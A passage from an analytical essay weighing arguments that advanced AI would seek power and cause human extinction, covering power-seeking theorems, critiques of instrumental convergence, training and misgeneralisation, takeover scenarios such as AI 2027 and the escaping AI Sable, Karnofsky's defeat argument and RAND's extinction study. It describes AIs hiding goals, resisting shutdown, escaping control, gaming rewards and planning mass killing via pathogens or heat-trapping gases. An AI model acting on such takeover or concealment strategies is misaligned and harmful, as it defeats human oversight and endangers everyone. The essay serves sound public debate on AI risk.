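The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once imagined an AI that turned the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recall this story and note that critics such as Pinker suspect people who tell such stories of projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner's team tried to settle the matter with a proof, and presented the finished version at a leading machine learning conference in 2021.

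Suppose, for example, that a machine can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Nobody knows how much the machine values each outcome, so we assign each one a value at random from the same range. Each of the four is equally likely to get the highest value, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 times in 100.

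The theorem is more general because it doesn't require the values to come from a particular range. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of these, and an outcome that requires staying on gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. They prove that, for any starting values, at least as many rearrangements favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. This is what they mean when they write that "most" goals make it best to keep options open.

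They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in it, and *V*\* is the total reward the agent would collect from there if it always acted as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones, and E means the average over all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a machine that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A machine that can move freely among three outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

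Turner and colleagues also apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who touches a ghost dies. They keep the rules of movement but replace the score with arbitrary rewards. For most choices of reward, the best strategy still avoids an early death, even though nobody has programmed the player to avoid ghosts. This is because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of final situations, while death leaves only one.

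The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally, meaning that it always finds the best course of action for its goal.
- The world has a finite number of possible states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Shutdown is a dead end that leads to a single outcome, while staying on leads to more.
- For the main result about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run.
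- Every rearrangement of the values counts equally.

An agent's patience matters a lot, because an agent that considers only its next reward gains nothing from having more options afterwards. Turner and colleagues admit that even superhuman systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments, but they expect their main conclusions to still hold.

They conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They did not prove this, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. Some press and forum versions of the argument omit that qualification. The theorem also does not follow from their definition of power alone. Turner's later work *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one move leads to a position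 with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, but the second move is best for two-thirds of the possible goals.

### From keeping options open to seizing control

An agent that keeps its options open may not be trying to control anyone. Gallow tested Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking which choices those desires would favor. He found that the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that allow it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

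The biases can also be small. In one example, an agent choosing among three acts has about a 38% chance of choosing the first, 33% the second and 29% the third. Gallow compares this to asking people for a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but they are still very unlikely to say 500,000,000.

One of Gallow's examples is a game of Russian roulette. At each turn the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Playing allows for more choices later, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. The bias toward keeping options open, which was supposed to make the machine protect itself, here leads it to risk death. Gallow also argues that killing off humanity might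 not keep an agent's options open, since people and their decisions create many of the choices it faces.

Thorstad objects to the method of counting outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it might count sheep. Suppose Dreamland contains ten states and staying on still offers three. By the theorem's reasoning, most goals favor going to Dreamland because it contains ten of the 13 outcomes. If that is right, engineers could make AI safer just by telling it about Dreamland. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would value ten ways of counting sheep about equally, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

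This weakens the three-in-four figure more than the idea behind it. An AI whose goal concerns the outside world can't advance that goal while counting sheep, however many ways it has to count them. But the conclusion then depends on what the goal is, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to avoid that dependence.

The 75% figure also assumes that resisting shutdown has no downside for the machine. Resisting might take time, carry risk or damage something else the machine values. If values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.25 from resisting reduces the chance that it is worthwhile from 75% to about 50%, and a loss of 0.5 reduces it to about 27%. *The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on instrumental convergence for its own argument but concedes that the size of the bias is the important unknown.

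Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, gives the best partial defense in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He agrees that the idea has a "grain of truth" and proves several versions of it. In his framework, an agent gains power when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. He also proves that this definition can't always determine which of two situations gives an agent more power.

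An agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between two kinds of power. The first would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. If the agent likes every outcome except one, it will prefer the first power, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the second gives it a five-in-six chance. If it likes only one outcome, it will prefer the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. Nobody can predict which power the agent will choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

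Absolute power, however, appeals to both of them. Tarsney defines it as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximizes its expected success can do better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about an AI with a good chance of overwhelming everyone else, and may predict fairly little about AIs in a world of many competing powers, where trying to seize control is risky. The doomers' case for the motive therefore depends partly on their case for the ability, because a superintelligence might have a strong reason to attempt a takeover that a less capable machine would have good reason to avoid.

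Tarsney adds that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't defer to one another. An AI that wanted what people want could be extremely powerful without anyone losing control, so the argument must include a reason to expect its goals to differ from theirs.

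### Does training give an AI the goal its makers intended?

AI companies don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers "usually try to specify a good reward function", but add that good ones may be hard to specify. Gallow assumed random desires only for the sake of argument. In an online discussion, he defended the assumption as the most natural and charitable reading of Bostrom he could find, and asked his critics which distribution they would prefer.

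Thorstad makes this the center of his case. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of rearranging the numbers would describe a criminal, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit a crime. He argues that an AI with a decent capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonably good data, likewise wouldn't need luck to end up with acceptable values.

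Doomers reply that training selects for behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. The usual method is gradient descent. A program measures the error in a neural network's output on an example, calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect that error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After a great many repetitions, the network performs well. But the error depends only on the outputs. If one network aims at honesty and another aims at pleasing the people who grade it, but both give the same answers throughout training, their measured error is the same.

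Simple systems have gone wrong in two ways. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent in a simulated garden whose reward depended on having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head so it saw none. In other cases the reward is right, but the agent learns a goal that only happened to match it during training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue keys as well as chests. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

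Thorstad thinks these examples show how crude the systems were. He tested a scenario from Russell on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already outdated, by asking whether it would give every living person tumors to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the instruction as people would, but weaker evidence about its goals, because con artists can also explain what honesty requires.

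Thorstad's stronger reply is that the agent confused keys with chests because its training never required it to tell the two goals apart. Broader training rules out more such confusions, and language models have had extremely broad training. But that training can't easily include a real opportunity to take over the world, which is the situation where doomers most need to know what a model's goals are.

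### Is training more like evolution or upbringing?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training is bound to give an AI preferences its developers didn't intend. They say that what AI companies imagine they are asking for differs from what they actually train the AI to do, and that the preferences the AI develops differ from both. In their view, nobody can predict how the AI will satisfy those preferences once it has more power. They call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict".

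Their main analogy is human evolution. Like AI training, natural selection makes many small adjustments and keeps those that score well, in this case by leaving more descendants. It produced creatures with desires for sweet and fatty food, sex, status and company, which tended to lead to descendants in the conditions of the time, rather than creatures whose overriding aim is to have as many descendants as possible. When people became able to change those conditions, they invented ice cream and contraception. An observer who knew only what natural selection favors would have struggled to predict either. Similarly, a company may train an AI to be helpful and end up with a machine that wants other things, which coincided with helpfulness only during training.

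Three founders of the AI company Mechanize made the best-known attack on this analogy in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They accept that evolution and gradient descent both make repeated adjustments to improve a score, but say the similarity more or less ends there. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what a person learns in life, so it influences behavior indirectly, by building a brain that then does its own learning. Gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behavior.

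Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training one algorithm that then trains another, so it's no surprise if the second has quirks that nobody could predict from the goal of the first. They think gradient descent is more like the learning in a human brain, which also adjusts the connections directly. They write that "You do get what you train for" in the case of a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, because the child will very probably come to consider it immoral too.

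This seriously weakens the analogy. Evolution is a single example, and it differs from gradient descent in a way that directly affects how predictable the results are. Anyone who uses it to show that an AI's goals will *almost certainly* be alien has to explain why the difference doesn't matter.

The best answer came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where another user had reposted the essay. The commenter argued that developers can adjust every number in a network without controlling what those numbers come to represent. They write a measure of error and a rule for reducing it, rather than choosing each adjustment, and the two together are simple enough that they "would easily fit into DNA". So if evolution has only coarse control because it works through a short recipe for learning, the same is true of AI companies. With a much better understanding of neural networks, companies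 might use their access to the numbers to shape particular motives, but the commenter thought the best current practice was to pick some measures of error by feel and see what works.

That answer leaves out the training data. A large language model is trained on trillions of words of human writing, which shape it in great detail, and a genome contains nothing comparable. Barnett and colleagues are therefore probably right that a trained network's ordinary behavior is much more predictable than the tastes of an evolved animal. But the data are examples of what to write, and they don't specify a motive for writing it. If two motives would lead to the same words, more examples of those words won't determine which motive the model learns.

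The comparison with upbringing also has a weakness. Evolution has already given children a capacity for affection, shame and sympathy, and much of moral education consists of directing those feelings. It is an open question whether a network acquires anything equivalent by learning to predict human writing. Barnett and colleagues say that even the bad behavior of recent models, such as blackmail and cheating, looks human rather than alien, which they find encouraging.

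Another commenter on the forum thought the argument about alien minds was a distraction. The commenter wrote that there would also be a high risk of disaster if a single human became superintelligent, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's and would probably be selfish. On this view, an AI company could raise its system as well as parents usually raise a child and still produce something too dangerous to put in charge of the world.

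## How could an AI kill everyone?

An AI with a reason to resist its makers would still have to beat them. Data centers need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people provide all three. It isn't obvious how a program running on other people's computers could kill eight billion humans, many of whom live far from any computer.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend splitting such a claim into transitions and asking what might stop each one. Adapted to a rogue AI, their sequence looks roughly like this:

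1. The AI becomes capable of planning and carrying out an attack.
2. It gains access to the physical world, through machines it controls or people who do what it asks.
3. It causes harm on the scale of a whole civilization.
4. People fail to stop it.
5. The last survivors die.

Evidence for one transition isn't evidence for the next. A system can be very good at mathematics and have almost no influence outside the setting where people use it. Its effect on the world also depends on how long it keeps running, how much it may do without asking permission, and which machines it can reach. The transitions also don't have to come in this order, since people might lose the ability to respond long before anything harms them.

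### Two stories in which everyone dies

The most detailed published account of the whole sequence is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), whose final massacre Pinker quotes. In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI agents to speed up its research and stay ahead of a Chinese rival. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its newest model, Agent-2, might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, though the team can't tell whether it would try to. By the middle of that year, agents have automated most of the company's research and made it about ten times faster. The agents then create Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

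The company then finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 because the Chinese are close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the successor wins the trust of the American government. Robots and factories multiply. American and Chinese AIs eventually design a joint system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months and then kills them.

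Kokotajlo's team meant this scenario as a forecast and says its goal was "predictive accuracy", though it also called the job "an impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war would go. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers. It wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and later added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, according to the scenario, superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete. That description doesn't fit a forecast with two endings. The accuracy of the scenario's predictions for particular dates is a separate question from whether its account of the killing makes sense.

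In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable, built by a fictional company called Galvanic. One night its developers give it an enormous amount of computing power and leave it to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable concludes that it would achieve more with extra resources and without the company's restrictions. It hides this conclusion, and a copy later escapes.

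Sable is clever but still needs people to run the power stations and chip factories. It also holds off on building a much smarter successor, because the successor might not share its goals, the same alignment problem that Galvanic failed to solve. So it releases an engineered disease that gives people cancer. Governments and companies turn to AI to find treatments and replace the workers they have lost. Sable makes itself vastly more capable only once machines can maintain themselves, and its industry then kills the last people as a side effect.

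Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Sable story as one path among many, not as the one they expect, to show that an AI could get from a computer to control of the physical world even if it started without any miraculous technology. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's explicit premises, the first of which is that a superintelligent AI "would be capable of destroying humanity if it wanted to". A review in Lawfare counts whether this is true among three questions that the book leaves open and perhaps can't settle.

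A story about an AI killing everyone can show that no step is obviously impossible, and critics can point to the exact step they find unbelievable. But it can't settle whether an AI could do it, or how often an attempt would fail, because the writer decides when the humans notice that something is wrong.

In both stories, the killing comes late. Consensus-1 already has factories and robots when it attacks, and Sable keeps most people alive until it no longer needs them.

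### Would human-level AI be enough?

In both stories the AI ends up far more capable than any human. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being that capable. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside the question of motive. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether the AIs would win.

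Each of his AIs can do what a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. But there are a great many of them, because developing an AI takes far more computing power than running one. A company that has just finished training such a system could use the same computers to run copies of it. The number of copies it could run for a time *T* is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *T*)

where *C* is the number of operations that training required and *r* is the number of operations per second that one copy needs. Suppose that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and a copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> per second. Dividing one by the other gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work, or about 317 million years, so the company could run about 317 million copies for a year.

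Karnofsky estimates the number of AIs at "several hundred million". That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce, more than 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expects the number to grow, because the AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways for each AI to run on fewer of them.

His starting figure depends heavily on training taking so much computation. If a human-level AI took only 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and each copy needed as much computing power as before, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies, closer to the workforce of a large company than the population of a large country. The number could be higher, because methods that reduce the computation needed for training might also reduce what each copy needs to run, and other data centers could run copies too. Still,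 better training methods could make the first population much smaller than Karnofsky supposed, which would give people more time to notice a problem.

Karnofsky uses an analogy to answer the objection that software has no body. He imagines an enormous and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, since they could earn money, recruit allies on Earth and operate machines remotely. The analogy is persuasive about how software could gain access to the physical world, since plenty of people already take instructions and payment from employers they have never met.

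Karnofsky is less persuasive about coordination. Many people expect rival companies and governments to have AIs that would keep each other in check. He replies that this won't help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together, because then only the total strength of AIs against that of humans matters. But he assumed this cooperation at the start. Copies of one model would probably cooperate more easily than human conspirators do. It is much less clear that models from competing companies would, and a single AI that warned its operators could spoil the plan. Tarsney's work on power-seeking suggests that the motive for a takeover is also hardest to predict in a world with many competing powers.

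Karnofsky's conclusion is also about defeat rather than extinction. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Doomers often compare humanity to the Aztecs, who faced a small Spanish force with weapons they had never seen. The Spanish won with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies, and the effect on the population was catastrophic. Yet more than a million people still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. A conqueror who wants land and labor has no reason to hunt down everyone, and even one who wanted to would find it very difficult.

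### Why killing everyone is harder than causing a disaster

Gary Marcus presses hardest for an explanation of how AI would kill everyone. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to a television interview with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Marcus supposes, for the sake of argument, that machines are superintelligent, are trying to take over the world, and can't be unplugged. Even then, he writes, someone has to explain how "the combination of motive and superintelligence" would kill the entire species. He says he has never seen a doomer do this with any sophistication. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best attempt, and finds it entertaining and useful as a call to take the risks seriously, but he calls its account of extinction weak and unconvincing. He also accuses doomers of underrating people and of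 knowing nothing about how wars work.

Marcus had given his main reasons a year earlier, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. People are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are "remarkably resourceful", he wrote. He thought a catastrophe was likely, but that an attack with a homemade biological weapon, for example, would do great damage without coming close to killing everyone.

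The same post explains why Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of extinction to about 3% in July 2025. He had considered what could happen if a rich and reckless person put poorly controlled AI into a worldwide fleet of robots, and he named Elon Musk, who hoped to build tens of billions of them. The AI in this scenario wouldn't have to be very intelligent, because a human would already have given it the physical access that Marcus thought AI otherwise lacked. He raised his estimate only a little because he thought there was almost no chance of a billion such robots this decade.

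Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* reports a related complaint, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect to cause it. An expert in training neural networks may not know much about epidemics or nuclear weapons. The best answer is to ask experts in those subjects.

### What RAND found

Researchers at RAND, an institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined how AI could kill everyone in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed and led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous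 and scattered.

They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of society or the deaths of billions as killing everyone. They worked out how far an AI could push three familiar threats: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

The team found that nuclear war would be very unlikely to cause extinction, even if an AI somehow fired all of the little over 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear-armed countries. People are too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone directly. Even if the AI chose the targets that would burn most, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Some people would probably survive, and their descendants could repopulate the planet.

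The team found disease more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill more than 99.99995% of humanity to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors. The team still judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that an AI could help spread them around the world quickly.

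The main obstacle was isolation, because communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and even the deadliest disease can't kill people it doesn't reach. If just one person in a million stayed out of reach, 8,000 people would survive, and the AI would need another way to find and kill them.

The team concluded that even a faster version of today's warming wouldn't cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organize production on that scale without international monitors detecting it.

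The findings largely contradicted the original hypothesis. Two of the three threats could in principle kill everyone, although Vermeer stresses that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that all would be "immensely challenging". People who cite the study as a refutation of the doomers are citing what the team expected more than what it found. The study is also much better evidence than either of the stories, because the team expected the opposite result and checked physical quantities.

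The team identified four things that an AI would need:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, because finishing off the survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

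According to the team, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

The goal is the least secure item on that list, because it follows from the team's framing of the project as a deliberate attempt at extinction. Sable's last victims die although killing them was never its purpose, and a machine that made the planet uninhabitable for its own reasons would kill people in bunkers whether or not it was looking for them. The other three items are harder to do without.

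*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* covers only three threats. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, concludes that human extinction would require events that history suggests are very improbable or that have no precedent. A new kind of agent that can plan around obstacles would be unprecedented, so the historical record is less reassuring about AI than about volcanoes, but the lack of precedent gives no reason to think such an agent would succeed.

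### Can we predict the winner without predicting the moves?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for a believable method with a comparison to chess. A beginner who plays Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. But the beginner can be almost certain of losing.

Chess players have a formula for this. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of

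*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and an advantage of 800 points gives about 0.99. The formula contains no information about openings or tactics, so it is quite possible to be confident about who will win and ignorant about how.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, objected that the RAND study had given no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. In its view, RAND's researchers had tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. One commenter replied that even a superhuman machine would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious first step was to name one that RAND had missed.

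The Observatory is right that ruling out one method doesn't rule out the rest. But chess ratings are based on past games, and there is no record of past contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal forces on a board both can see. A strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker one, and an AI would start at a far greater disadvantage because people own almost everything in the physical world.

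Greater intelligence can make up for a shortage of resources more in some contests than in others. At noughts and crosses, a genius can only draw against a careful child. War, persuasion and engineering leave much more room for skill, though probably less than chess, because luck, delay and missing information affect both sides. The comparison with chess therefore works for an AI whose advantage is large enough to overcome a very poor starting position, but it doesn't show how large that advantage would have to be.

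### Could an AI finish the work slowly?

The Observatory's other reply seems to me stronger than the chess comparison.

One post points out that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. On this view, an AI needs only to frighten or cripple its opponents enough to take control. It can then cause extinction, if it wants to, "by any means and over any timespan". One reply to the post adds that the AI would have billions of years to do so.

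The Dutch case supports both halves of the argument better than the Observatory's brief account suggests. During the occupation, the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, which they could not have done by bombing cities. But they had an army on the ground and a working civil service to give orders to. Thousands of Jews survived in hiding until outside forces ended the occupation. A program without soldiers or robots would have much more difficulty turning surrender into control, although no outside force could rescue humanity if it succeeded.

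Sienicki and Sienicki note that avoiding extinction for a fixed period is different from avoiding it forever, so the definition of success also depends on the time span. RAND's isolated communities might survive a plague but still be wiped out if machines searched for them for a century. However, a long campaign also gives survivors time to adapt and machines time to break down. It favors the AI only if the AI can repair itself, generate its own power and prevent people from rebuilding.

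### Could people still stop it in time?

The dispute over the last survivors therefore depends on whether an AI could first gain lasting control of the physical world, while people were still able to take that control away. If it controls mines, factories, power stations and robots that can run without human help, a few thousand people in bunkers and on submarines are a small obstacle. Without them, it can't kill everyone, and a very bad disaster may even destroy the machines it runs on.

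Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that people would be so helpless. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives "AI superpowers" to only one side, and that its biological attack is "far from the slam-dunk" that *AI 2027* describes. He argues that a world with cures for most diseases should be unusually good at detecting and treating a new one.

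Doomers can reply that the defenders' AI may be misaligned too. In *AI 2027*, the systems people would rely on for protection are the ones that kill them. If every company trains its models in much the same way, a flaw in the method could affect all of them at once, and having more AIs would add no protection. Buterin's objection is strongest if at least some powerful AIs do what their owners intend, so it depends partly on whether alignment succeeds.

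Sienicki and Sienicki describe the race between danger and defense as a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They admit that neither has an agreed unit. A growing gap doesn't prove that people have lost control, because they may have started with a wide margin of safety, nor are they necessarily safe if the gap stays constant. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of its time could not cause a loss of control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, and gain access to more real-world systems.

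Some made-up numbers show how much this point affects the estimate. Someone who gives each of the five transitions a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the overall probability at about 3%. Someone who agrees about capability and access, but thinks an AI with that much access would have a 90% chance of completing each of the other three transitions, puts it at about 18%, roughly six times as high.

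An AI might not have to seize this access. Karnofsky expects companies to put AIs in charge of large numbers of robots, and perhaps weapons, because doing so is profitable. Mines, factories and power stations are large and slow to build, so people would probably see an independent machine economy taking shape. They might welcome it, as they do in *AI 2027*.

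## Why would an AI use up what people need to live?

An AI that never attacked anyone could still cause human extinction if its factories, power plants and data centers took the land, light and cool air that people depend on. People often do this to other species. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares the danger to the one humans pose to ant colonies. A construction crew with no hostility toward ants will still destroy an anthill that is in the way of the foundations.

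Amadori and colleagues quote many statements of this idea, including one from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman thought a superintelligence would probably not "care about us much either way" but might wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal, because the resources people use could help with most goals. Nobody could hide from an unlivable planet, but making the planet unlivable in this way would take far more industry than exists today.

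### The paperclip maximizer

The most famous illustration comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

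Bostrom argued that a machine need not have human motives, which could make it benign as well as dangerous. Just before introducing the paperclips, he wrote that a superintelligence could quite plausibly have serving humanity as its highest goal and no desire to revolt. He ends the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", partly because it could protect them from other dangerous technologies.

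The reference entry *paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because hardly anyone would give a powerful AI the goal of making them, and because that goal has none of the emotional associations of curing cancer or winning a war. If a goal this dull could lead to extinction, the danger doesn't come from malice.

Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, considers a related danger, in which someone gives an advanced AI a poorly thought-out prompt, with disastrous results. In Bostrom's case the mistake is in the machine's goal, so the machine doesn't have to misunderstand anyone.

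Pinker has called the paperclip scenario preposterous. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now* published by Popular Science, he argues that it requires designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He also argues that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra feature that engineers might forget to install. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as calling a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all others "artificially stupid", and unlike anything an advanced society would build and empower.

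The argument that an AI would use up resources people need doesn't require the AI to have a single goal. Suppose it has a hundred goals, and a modest amount of energy is enough to satisfy 99 of them. If the last one is to prove as many theorems as possible, the AI would still benefit from another power station. This is an application of instrumental convergence, which Bostrom (2012) defended as a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. Pinker is right that nobody is likely to build Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which does have a single goal. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) argues that such thought experiments reveal more about human intuitions and fears than about AI, and the paperclip story deserves that criticism as a forecast.

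Some AIs might have no open-ended goal and stop once they had done enough. Yudkowsky's main reply is that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work. The commercial argument is a good reason to expect AIs that persist with difficult tasks, but a weaker reason to expect AIs that always want more, because customers also want a product that stops when the job is done.

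### Matter, energy and rivals

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, set out the standard reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and asks why it wouldn't leave them alone.

He starts from Yudkowsky's remark about AI that people are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". This is weak as a claim about human bodies alone, because all the people alive weigh roughly 400 million tons, about one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass. The remark makes more sense if it includes everything people depend on, such as soil, water, metals and the space their cities occupy.

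Soares puts more weight on energy. He recalls that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square meter of sunlight provides in a day, though he warns that he hasn't checked this figure for years. Even if it is correct, burning every forest would give the AI a one-time gain equal to only about ten days of sunlight on the same land. Soares answers that an indifferent machine would use both the forests and the sunlight, as long as each source yields more energy than collecting it requires. He adds that even a small head start could matter to an AI that wants to spread through space, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

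An AI could get far more energy from the Sun than from any source on Earth. To capture it, the AI could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star. If the sphere left no gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, the planet would freeze.

The remaining reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the second might seriously threaten the first. Soares thinks getting rid of people would be easier than watching them closely enough, forever, to prevent this.

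The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Soares's post. He estimated that even a moderately advanced machine civilization could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter pointed out that guarding each human with several superintelligent police officers need not take many more resources than keeping that human alive. These replies are persuasive for a machine that has already taken control but less so for one still struggling for it, and Christiano agreed that a weak AI might find it easiest to kill most people.

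### What would it cost to spare the Earth's sunlight?

The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches very little of its light. At the Earth's distance *d*, the light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is the planet's radius. Its share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometers and orbits about 149.6 million kilometers from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

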